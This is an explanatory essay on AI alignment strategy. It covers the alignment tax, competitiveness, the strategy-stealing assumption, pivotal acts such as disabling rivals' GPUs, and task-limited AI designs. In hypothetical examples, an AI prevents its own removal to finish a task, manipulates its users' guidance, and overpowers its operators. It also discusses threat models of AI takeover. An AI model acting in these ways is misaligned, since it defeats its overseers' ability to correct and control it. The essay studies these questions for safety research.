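# Pivotal Acts and Task-Limited AI: Can a Slow, Costly Safe System Be Enough?

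## Why would a safe AI method have to keep up with unsafe ones?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that reliably tries to do what its legitimate operators intend and does not cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, told Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns a system's aims, not its ability, so a system can be aligned or misaligned at any level of skill, from a weak chess program to a superb strategist.

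The difficulty arises because developers train a modern AI, adjusting a vast number of internal values until its output scores well on some measure, instead of specifying its aims directly. Christiano told the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours that it is easy to train for profit, for visits to a website, or for users pressing a button to say that the AI did well. None of these is quite what people want. The gap matters little in a program that recommends films, but it could matter a great deal in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Christiano expects intelligent machines to end up making most of the world's decisions.

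### The alignment tax

Making AI aligned usually takes extra money or time, or makes the AI less capable. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the alignment tax as this additional cost relative to unaligned AI.

Suppose two companies build similar models. One trains its model as cheaply as it can, for $1 billion. The more cautious company adds human checks and extra rounds of training against dangerous behaviour, and spends $1.3 billion. It pays that extra 30% only once, before launch. But its model also drafts every answer twice so that a checking program can pick the safer draft, which makes each answer slower and about twice as expensive to compute.

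Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from his time leading OpenAI's safety team, gives these costs separate names. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a raw model and one that is fit to release. The performance tax is whatever the aligned model does worse, and Leike puts a figure on it by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back to the unaligned model's score. Drafting every answer twice is a tax of 100%. Drafting four answers for one task in ten, and a single answer for the rest, is a tax of 30%. (Leike wrote 40%; a commenter on Leike's post corrected the sum, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.)

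The alignment tax is not always large, and it can even be negative when alignment makes a better product. Leike roughly guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5–20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. Customers mostly preferred InstructGPT, and in OpenAI's tests people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike does not expect the same techniques to keep working once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. Developers will then need other methods, and the InstructGPT figures are a poor guide to what those will cost.

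Competition magnifies the effect of a positive tax. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, and Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in that market. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. He concedes that the products also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

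### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

A safe method's competitiveness is how close it comes to matching unsafe ones. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished two kinds. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the safe training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the things people want advanced AI for, such as filling the economic roles they expect AGI to fill. In the example above, the extra $300 million reduces the training competitiveness of the cautious company's method, and the slow answers reduce its performance competitiveness.

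A method can be competitive in training but not in performance, or the reverse. One of Hubinger's proposals trains AI agents in a complicated simulated world where honesty and cooperation help them succeed. Gathering experience in such a world is slow and expensive compared with training a model on text, so the proposal may fail on training competitiveness however good the resulting agents are. Another proposal trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the same model as assistants, and repeats this as the model improves. Hubinger expects it to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. How serious this limit is depends on which jobs create the economic demand for AGI.

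A good safety proposal has to be safe itself and also lower the risk from AI that other people build, so being slow or weak counts against it. Hubinger gives the example of the proposal to "do nothing", which has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but is useless because everyone else carries on as before.

How much it matters if a safe method lags in performance, cost or date depends on how advanced AI arrives. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post first published by the research group AI Impacts, compares the importance of these three factors in several imagined futures. In one, a single project's AI improves so abruptly that its owner gains decisive power over everyone else. Date matters far more than performance or cost in this case, because a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, billions of AGI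 agents gradually take over the world economy across several decades while no one holds most of the power. A delay then hardly matters, and the cheapest and most capable designs shape the future. Christiano commented that performance and cost usually trade off smoothly, so a method can be described as "competitive with X% overhead". His own research aimed for an overhead of about 10%, though he acknowledged that the best existing implementation would not meet that target.

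### Christiano's case for competitiveness

Ten per cent is a demanding target, and Christiano's reasons for it come from how he expects people to behave. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody yet knows how to build AI that is both maximally effective and robustly beneficial, so anyone who deploys AI has to trade one quality against the other. Competitive pressure pushes people towards effectiveness, and in particular towards AI that is good at gaining influence or navigating conflict.

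There would be pressure to keep up with unsafe AI even without a war or an arms race. Christiano imagines a world where property is perfectly secure, so everyone keeps what they own whatever others do. A cautious person there could ignore the rush and take decades to get AI right. In the actual world, most resources are still unclaimed, including nearly everything in space, and faster technological progress brings a larger share of them. If one country is ten years ahead of another in technology, it will probably expand first and end up with more. So people can't go slowly while others go fast without losing out. Christiano called competition "the only reason there's a problem", but quickly added that people would also deploy AI early just to be richer next year. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large.

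A safe but uncompetitive method can fail because its users abandon it, as Leike's customers would. It can also fail if they keep using it, because their share of markets, territory or military power may shrink until rivals using less safe methods decide how things go. A government that keeps a weaker but safer AI adviser through a long rivalry faces the second problem. The method works as designed but makes little difference to the outcome.

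Opting out is no easier for individuals. In his conversation with Filan, Christiano asked whom people would delegate to instead if AI became a really efficient way to get things done. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AI systems. Anyone who refused to use those systems would be refusing most of the world's labour, and getting everyone to refuse together would be a very hard coordination problem.

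The argument relies on several developers advancing at roughly the same pace. A long period in which several actors hold comparable advanced AI and compete is called a multipolar transition. Christiano thinks it conceivable that an early developer could have a huge advantage, take its time and still reshape the world. He thinks it much more likely that the first developers of any given capability will be working among AI systems that are almost as good, which leaves them little room to slow down. For example, a human-level AI could not seize every vulnerable computer on the internet, because much dumber AIs would already have seized the easy ones. Rivals' chances of catching up also depend on how fast AI improves. Christiano told Filan his best guess is that one to five years will separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. He supposed that Eliezer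 Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, would see a good chance of it taking a single month, in which rivals could do very little to catch up.

Christiano sees two responses to the trade-off. Developers can agree together to accept the disadvantages of safe methods, which takes persuasion or coordination, or researchers can reduce those disadvantages until they are easy to accept. He has worked mainly on the second. In *Desiderata for AI Alignment* he asks for algorithms that are competitive, scalable and secure, meaning that they hold up when an adversary is looking for their weak points. He thinks most research programmes are very unlikely to produce algorithms with all three properties.

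In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a lower standard. He counts the problem as solved even if the solution does not let careful developers keep pace with extremely incautious ones, and he adds that people can give up some of the benefits of AI for safety. This is a reasonable way to define a technical problem, but solving it would not remove the incautious developers.

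### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most careful account of what an aligned AI would have to match borrows an idea from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could "steal" it by making any opening move and then playing as though they were second, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

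*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies strategy stealing to competition with AI, building on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Dividing the people into 99 groups with equal resources gives 100 players of the same size. Suppose also that for any plan the AI could use to gain influence, each group has a counterpart plan that works just as well. Then the players differ only in their aims, so each can expect 1/100 of the influence over the future, and the people together can expect 99/100.

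The middle step of the argument is the strategy-stealing assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". People can later use flexible influence, such as money, machines or secure territory, for whatever they choose. They need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

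If the assumption holds, people do not have to defeat unaligned AI or prevent anyone from building it, since an AI that starts with a small share keeps a small share. But the assumption requires aligned systems to be as good as unaligned ones at every activity through which an actor can gain lasting power, including research, investment, persuasion and war. If an aligned AI equals its rivals in everything except weapons design, the rivals can still gain power through better weapons, and people relying on the aligned AI cannot copy that strategy.

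The assumption also implies that, over a long competition, a small tax that compounds does far more harm than a large one-time tax. If the illustrative 30% surcharge applies once, the people's 99 units of resources buy only what 76 units buy for the unaligned AI, and their expected share falls from 99% to about 98.7%. If it slows growth instead, so that the AI's resources double every year and the people's every 1.3 years, the AI draws level after about 29 years.

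Misalignment is the most obvious way for the assumption to fail, since an unaligned AI could apply better thinking to its own goals than people could get applied to theirs. Christiano lists ten others. Some goals may be easier to pursue than human ones because progress towards them is easier to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. An AI that could survive a disaster can also threaten to cause one, while people are more fragile and may have no equivalent threat.

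A small game shows the problem with threats. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and then B, and each may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though both players have the same moves and A goes first. Taylor's argument doesn't cover this game because it requires one side's gain to be exactly the other side's loss, and here A would rather lose than risk ruin.

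Even a perfect technical solution to alignment might not be enough. In an exploratory talk, Carlsmith considers a world where technical alignment is solved but good values still lose ground to "locust-like" values that seek growth and power for their own sake.

### If the competition could be stopped

In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment writer Wei Dai said the assumption is really a goal that researchers should try to make true. He thought this made sense only if matching the strategies of unaligned AI would secure most of what people want and would not be too hard. Otherwise, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing them. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments, and agreed that the research goal could use a better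 name.

Dai's alternative already had supporters. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, Christiano cares more about aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, while MIRI is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI when he wrote his overview, allowed for both positions. He wrote that a safe system can reduce the overall risk by showing others how to build safe AI or by helping with alignment research. It can also give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to impose their will on everyone else, which they could use to reduce the danger from other AI.

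Every argument for competitiveness in this section depends on rivals continuing to develop unsafe AI. If someone could stop them, for instance by a pivotal act (a single action, usually done with a powerful AI, that prevents others from deploying unsafe AGI), the safe system would no longer seem to need to be competitive. It could be expensive, slow and poor at most things, as long as it could do that one job and was ready in time.

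## What is a pivotal act, and how could it excuse a slow, costly safe system?

In *Pivotal act*, part of the background reading he wrote on the website Arbital for people new to AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market would qualify, because people would afterwards face the same danger from misaligned AI as before.

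Yudkowsky wrote the entry with limited AI in mind. He wanted to find a pivotal act such that an AI able to perform it, but unable to do certain other things, would be much safer to build. It is trivial to make a perfectly safe AI that can't perform any pivotal act. His examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The difficulty is in making one that is limited enough to be safe but still capable of a pivotal act.

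### Why the definition is guarded

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Someone whose project matters less than they hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant through a long chain of effects. Almost anything is relevant to the far future in that sense, so a loose definition would not help anyone decide what to work on.

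One of Yudkowsky's examples is a theorem-proving oracle, an AI its developers distrust so much that they let it output only proofs of mathematical statements they have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so the developers learn only that the statement is provable. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could be, but nobody knows of a statement whose provability would save the world. Yudkowsky argues that even if the oracle advanced mathematics, which helps alignment research, it would be one of very many contributions to mathematical progress and would leave the basic situation unchanged. He allows that someone may yet think of a brilliant use for it, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority.

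His main positive example also involves a restricted AI. It cannot model human minds in any detail, but it can design and build advanced machinery. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use the device to run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed. A century of thinking would then take less than four days. The copies might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but the act counts as pivotal because the researchers no longer have to race the rest of the world and have almost unlimited time to check their work.

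Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards, and dealing them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal. Nor would a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though Yudkowsky calls that highly desirable.

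The last case shows a drawback of the definition, which covers only single acts that change the situation and so leaves out other things worth doing. Forty cards that each added one percentage point would improve the odds as much as one very good card, yet none of them would be pivotal. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks people otherwise drift towards comfortable projects whose effects are too small to notice. He concedes that nobody would need to argue about what is "pivotal" if they could put solid numbers on each project's effect.

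### How people use the term

When Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital entry in 2015, "pivotal" described any event that would settle the future, for good or bad, including an AI destroying humanity. Researchers repeatedly found that they had no precise term for the winning actions alone. By late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that decisively win or greatly raise the odds of winning, and the Arbital entry now has this definition. The bad events are called existential catastrophes.

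Many people use the term more narrowly, as the previous section did, to mean shutting down all rival AGI projects. This sense matters most for the competitiveness argument. Wei Dai gave the example of destroying or disabling rivals' computing hardware and then preventing them from buying or building more. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, but also uploading researchers and greatly enhancing human intelligence. The narrow sense leaves out acts like uploading, which stops no one but makes the careful side so much faster that its rivals' speed hardly matters.

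Others use the term more loosely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to get safe, useful work from AI systems that only make predictions, gives a significant advance in AI safety research as its main example of a pivotal act. Its other suggestions for reducing the risk include persuading developers to slow down and making very profitable predictions about technology. The profits resemble Yudkowsky's billion dollars on the stock market. A research advance might qualify, but only if it changed the odds about as much as the fifty fast researchers would.

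It is harder to say whether a delay counts as a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the forum writer Raemon complained that people were applying the term to anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can be part of a pivotal act if the people causing it also have a way to use the extra years to reach a good outcome. A six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives those six years. Without a second plan, the delay only postpones the problem.

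Another commenter there wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions. The commenter argued that a nuclear power plant is safe because its designers add many layers of protection, and that a dramatic rescue is a poor substitute for them. A defender of the term answered that AGI is too unlike past events for such general rules to settle anything. The dispute is partly about whether many modest measures can add up to safety. If they can, a safe AI might help without performing any single great act. Yudkowsky argues that they will not add up in time.

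### Yudkowsky's argument that one large act is necessary

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The relevant steps are these:

1. The means of building AGI spread. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build it.
2. Others therefore catch up quickly. Yudkowsky's figure is that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too.
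3. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this. They prevent it only if progress in both hardware and software comes to a complete halt all over the world.
4. An AI that is safe because it is weak stops none of the others, and sooner or later one of them will build something stronger.
5. Therefore, while only one or a few actors have AGI, someone must use it to do one very large thing that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Alignment researchers have to be able to align a system powerful enough for that.

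The argument also depends on another premise from his list, that an unaligned AI at this level of ability kills everyone. If people could survive early disasters, rivals might learn from them and stop on their own.

Step 2 is an estimate that he does not derive from data, and in the same passages he also mentions six months, one year and three years. The conclusion holds whichever figure is right, since a rival who arrives after three years is as deadly as one who arrives after six months. But the figure matters to anyone planning the act, because it sets the deadline.

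Step 3 has to rule out every alternative to a pivotal act, because steps 1, 2 and 4 show only that something has to stop the later developers. A treaty could stop them if governments enforced it strictly enough to halt progress in chips and algorithms. Yudkowsky's premise allows such a treaty in principle, so a reader who thinks governments could achieve it can accept every other step without concluding that an AI must stop the later developers.

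The argument changes what a safety researcher should aim for. In explaining its strategy to donors, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach it, people would need a stable period in which to work out what they want, and before that someone would have to end the period of acute risk. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk would take new technology, which an AGI could help develop by carrying out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks. It wanted developers to build a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the capabilities those tasks require, because each further capability would make alignment harder.

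"Minimal" describes the system's abilities, and MIRI added a note to keep readers from applying the word to its alignment. Developers should still work very hard to over-engineer the system for safety while limiting what it can do.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most large AI models. He imagines an AI that designs tiny machines, which spread across the world, find the GPUs and destroy them. He does not recommend this act, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated open environment without harming people, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

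He uses burning all GPUs as his example because he thinks every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably discuss. If he named an act he favoured, the discussion would turn to whether it was outrageous. This example lets him say roughly how powerful an AI would have to be while truthfully denying that he wants anyone to burn the GPUs. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power required, and points out that otherwise it would be the easiest sufficient act and he would have to recommend it.

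The example serves as a test for alignment proposals. A researcher with a promising technique should ask how it would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky thinks many clever proposals fail this test because the system they would produce is either too weak for the job or strong enough but no longer easy to align. For the same reason, he denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, which are ones that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Andrew Critch criticizes plans built around pivotal acts, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he quotes this claim and says he believes it is correct.

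Other people cannot easily check the measure. Yudkowsky said in discussion that he could see an act considerably easier than melting the GPUs, but he did not name it there. If that act were much easier, the test would reject proposals that could have worked. The test also assumes that the AI must destroy or disable something. An AI that could upload researchers could still be pivotal by Yudkowsky's definition, and aligning it would be a different, perhaps easier, problem.

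### Where the demand for competitiveness relaxes

A developer who plans a pivotal act has a deadline, and that deadline replaces most of what competitiveness would otherwise require. Suppose the leading developer could finish a dangerous, unaligned AGI in D months if it cut every corner. Its nearest incautious rival is L months behind, so the rival will finish after D + L months. If the leader builds its system safely, the work takes longer by a fraction t, the alignment tax measured in time. The safe system is ready after D + tD months, and the act takes another A months. The leader succeeds if it finishes first:

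D + tD + A < D + L, which simplifies to tD + A < L.

The extra time for safety plus the time for the act must be less than the lead. As an invented example, suppose the leader has 12 months of development left before adding safety work, a lead of 6 months, and an act that takes 2. If safety adds a fraction t to development time (the tax), then 12t + 2 must be less than 6, so t must be less than one third. With a tax of 25%, safety adds 3 months and the act takes 2, leaving a month to spare. With a tax of 40%, the leader finishes the act about three and a half weeks after the rival has its unsafe AGI.

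One third is a loose limit compared with the 10% overhead that Christiano aimed for, but the larger difference is that the condition ignores both money and the system's skill at anything other than the act. The safe system may cost any amount that its developer can afford. It could be useless for running a company, designing films or winning customers, and it could lose every market to its rivals in the long run. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, an aligned AI had to keep up everywhere, but here it only needs to perform a single act well enough.

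Recurring costs also matter much less to a developer who acts within months, because the compounding tax in the earlier example took decades to do its damage.

A team that plans a pivotal act still needs training competitiveness, but in a weaker form. It can use up almost all of its lead instead of having to keep it, but only once, and it needs to have a lead in the first place. A developer level with its rivals has no lead (L = 0), so any tax is too large.

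The safe system can't be too slow, because slowness lengthens the act. Suppose the two-month act in the example consists entirely of the AI's thinking. If the safe system runs at half the speed, the act takes four months, and the highest acceptable development tax falls from one third to one sixth. If it runs at a third of the speed, the act takes the whole six-month lead, and the plan fails even if safe development takes no extra time. Slow thinking matters less when most of the act is physical work, such as building machines.

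A real team would also have to guess L. It could estimate its own timeline fairly well, but it would see its rivals only from outside, and they might have a breakthrough or steal its work. The sensible limit on the tax is therefore lower than the formula gives. The relevant rival is the first one that would deploy an unsafe AGI, which may not be the closest one if that rival is careful.

### How much of the lead safety might use

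By Yudkowsky's own guess at the tax, the six-month lead in the invented example is too short. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares a project that cuts all possible corners with one that hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less. With 12 months of development left, 50% is 6 months, so the careful team would use up its whole lead before starting the two-month act. It would need a lead of more than 8 months, and 50% is the low end of his estimate.

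His evidence is mostly analogy. Engineers spend far more on a space probe they cannot repair after launch than on one they could fix, and NASA has written nearly bug-free code at about 100 times the usual cost per line. These comparisons make a small tax look unlikely, but several are more about expense than calendar time, and a rich project can sometimes buy speed. Money would help less with some of his other reasons. For example, if humans have to approve every major step the AI takes, the work can't go faster than they can review it.

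In 2017, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, listed ways a team might use up this time in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. The list describes a fictional company that could push its AI into recursive self-improvement (repeatedly making itself more capable) within a year if it were reckless. The company wants alarms that go off when the system thinks about forbidden subjects, but it can't interpret the system's thoughts well enough to build them. When it tries to stop the system from reasoning about how to deceive people, the system loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. In one case, the planned act turns out to require detailed modelling of human psychology, which the team decides is unsafe, so it has to choose a different act and rebuild part of the system to suit it.

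That last case matters for the condition above because it shows that the tax depends on the act. A team that builds a safe AI before choosing a decisive use for it risks a long redesign. Soares concludes that a safety-conscious group would need a lead of more than a year, including unpublished ideas, and enough secrecy to protect them. His examples are imaginary, and he warns that he listed the first difficulties that came to mind. He worries most about a more basic failure, in which the team discovers that its AI wants to kill people and nobody knows how to change that.

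### What a large lead can substitute for

Wei Dai compares what he calls AI safety success stories, which are ways that safety research could lead to a good future. In one, the AI is a "pivotal tool" that answers questions or carries out tasks, performs one limited but pivotal act, and then stops and waits for instructions. In another, it is a "corrigible contender" (a corrigible AI is one that accepts correction), which has no long-term preferences of its own and follows its users' wishes, but keeps competing with other AGIs for resources and influence.

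The table gives some of Dai's ratings for all five of his stories.

| Success story | Accepts lower capability for the sake of safety? | Capability advantage needed | Assumes strong global coordination? | Difficulty of the safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton: an autonomous AI takes over the world and pursues human values | Yes | High | No | Very high |
| Pivotal tool | Yes | High | No | Medium |
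| Corrigible contender | No | None | No | High |
| Interim quality-of-life improver: limited AIs bring benefits while governments hold back advanced AI | Yes | None | Yes | Low |
| Research assistant: AIs help a leading project to extend its lead | Some | Low | No | Low |

The second and third columns show opposite requirements for the pivotal tool and the corrigible contender. The tool can be worse than unsafe AI in many respects but needs a large advantage over its rivals, while the contender needs no advantage but can't be worse than unsafe AI. The two columns involve different comparisons, so an AI can be far ahead of everything else that exists at the time and still be weaker than an unsafe AI built with the same resources would have been. A pivotal tool has to be in this position if making it safe greatly reduces its capability.

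Dai gave his own difficulty ratings and invited readers to disagree. He rated the pivotal tool's difficulty "medium", which looks optimistic beside Yudkowsky's view that any AI strong enough for the act is dangerous. He rated its reliance on "human safety" as high, because an obedient AI is only as wise as the people who instruct it. A commenter disagreed, imagining competent, careful developers whose act would prevent the worst misuse. But that assumes good operators, and a developer powerful enough to escape competition also escapes some of the pressures that would check its mistakes.

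The corrigible contender is the only story in the table that needs neither an advantage nor coordination, and the only one that fails if safety reduces capability. A safe AI can therefore be slow and costly if its owner is far ahead, or if governments keep everyone else from racing. MIRI used to plan around the first case, and worked on the technical problem until about 2022. MIRI (2025) now describes its aim as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence, and its recent work includes a draft international agreement. MIRI (2026) expects that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and points to widespread calls for a treaty to prohibit it.

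## Does limiting an AI to one task make it safer?

Dai's "pivotal tool" depends on the idea that an AI built to do a bounded job and then stop is easier to make safe than an AI that runs things on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* sets out the usual version of this idea, in which people give the system a series of orders that each take a bounded amount of effort to complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals autonomously.

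Other designs restrict the AI further. An oracle only answers questions, perhaps only those on a list its developers have approved. A tool AI classifies things or makes predictions and leaves every action to people. A genie is allowed to act in the world, so its safety depends on the size of the job and on how it carries out orders. Oracles and tools have no direct way to act, but people may still act on what they produce.

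### What a bounded task makes easier

Limiting an AI to one task helps most by reducing what its developers have to describe. For a sovereign, they must describe everything people value, because it will decide for itself what to do with the future. For a genie ordered to cure cancer, they must describe "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients or causing other serious harm, which is still difficult but leaves much less to get right.

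A genie can also check with its user before and during the job, provided it notices when an order is ambiguous. Its developers can try to limit its abilities to those the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. But whoever commands a genie faces a continuing temptation to misuse it. Arbital estimates that building a genie instead of a sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky advises researchers to list the problems of building a sovereign before they turn to genies, because people who start with genies tend to overlook some of those problems.

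The choice of task also matters. According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AI, so a plan with few risky-looking physical steps may still be a bad choice.

This can reverse the usual judgement of which task is riskier, as in a 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. This sounds much safer than Yudkowsky's example of tiny machines that spread through the open air. But Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail to solve alignment, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering. Ngo replied that the AI would only be solving intellectual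 problems, not acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever its developers call it.

The principle also applies to the AI's internal workings. An AI that looks for strategies in every field at once may find dangerous ones that its developers never considered. For routine work, they could build it to search only one field. It would need permission to search more widely, and its operators would check the results before it continued.

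### Stopping, side effects and correction

An AI with a small task can still have a reason to put unlimited effort into it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and each round of effort (another bucket, a check for leaks, a guard at the door) halves the chance that it isn't. After n rounds the probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 50% after one round and 99.9% after ten. It never reaches 100%, so the broomstick can always raise its score by continuing.

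A goal counts as a task only if the AI can't keep improving its score by putting in more effort. If the developers tell the broomstick that 95% is good enough, five rounds would achieve that, but so would a thousand, and the instruction doesn't rule out the larger plan. The broomstick therefore needs a preference for small plans as well as a target it can reach. Every process inside the AI must be limited in the same way. If one of them tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible", the AI as a whole still has an open-ended goal.

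Side effects are hard to limit for a similar reason. People can't list in advance everything that an AI told to fill a cauldron should leave alone, so researchers would like to give it a general instruction to have little impact. Yudkowsky warns that a naive version could lead the AI to reorganise the whole universe to minimise its measured impact. He still thinks a good version would be much easier to specify than everything people value. An AI following it would avoid unnecessary effects and tell its users about any large ones it expected, so they could check them.

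A bounded goal also doesn't make an AI accept correction. Suppose a broomstick is scored on whether it fills a cauldron. If someone takes it away when the cauldron is half full, the probability of a full cauldron falls, so the broomstick scores better if it prevents this. Having an AI ask users for guidance has a similar weakness, because the AI can raise its score by asking in a way that gets it the answer it needs.

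Yudkowsky combined these difficulties in the strawberry problem. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else of consequence. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take extraordinary technology, so success would show that the AI is powerful. It would also show that its developers can direct it at a goal they choose and that it stops when they want it to.

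Critics doubt that the strawberry problem, which asks an AI to make strawberries and do nothing else, is a good test of alignment. Nearly two people die every second, and an AI with good values might fail the test because it went on to help some of them. An AI that learns to make one strawberry may also learn the habit of making more. The strawberry problem might therefore be harder than the alignment problem people need to solve. Its defenders answer that "nothing else" means not steering the wider world, and that people could put all the necessary materials in a room or even a stadium. They also think the pivotal acts they find most promising are about as difficult as the strawberry problem. The test is fair for an AI built to perform a pivotal act, which has to do something powerful and then stop, but not for every AI that might turn out well.

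### Why a weak AI may not be enough

These problems would matter less if a weak AI could do the job, since a weak AI that fails to stop can't do much damage. Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 list that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because if such an act were easy, people could do it now without AI. They can't, he argues, because their opponents would be roughly as capable as they are. They need an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and he does not think any AI with that ability is weak enough to be safe.

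He compares such an AI to the core of a nuclear reactor. Engineers have to design the core so that it doesn't melt down, and then keep that design working. The developers of a pivotal AI would likewise be running a system that could kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and they would have to design it to do neither.

Developers also can't train the AI by having it practise the real task over and over. A chess program can lose a million practice games with little harm or expense, but a million failed attempts at building tiny self-copying machines would be too dangerous and expensive. Nobody could try even a thousand times to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice. Developers therefore have to train the AI on cheap, safe tasks and hope that both its abilities and its good behaviour carry over to the real one. The real task gives it options it never had in training, such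 as overpowering its operators.

Yudkowsky says people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one, which is only as convincing as the search was thorough. He also gives a reason why none should exist. That reason applies to jobs that capable opponents are trying to prevent, not to everything people can't do, since a calculator does things people can't and is harmless. It is therefore a stronger objection to plans to disable rivals than to plans that rely on research nobody would try to stop. Whether a narrow system could be good enough at such research is a separate question.

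Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how closely ability and goal-seeking are connected. Ngo thought developers could train an AI mainly to make predictions or prove theorems, and that it might far exceed human ability without having goals about the real world. He saw the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do several reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied by analogy that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thinks the reasoning that proves hard theorems has more in common with the reasoning that manipulates people than it seems to.

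Yudkowsky conceded that his view of intelligence did not rule out an AI proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns. He also thought an AI trained only on fields like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were as intelligent as a slow-witted person, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo expected the safe range to extend well above that, at least for AIs that only answer questions. How much work a task-limited system can safely do depends on the size of that range, which neither of them had a way to measure.

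### Small tasks and checked results

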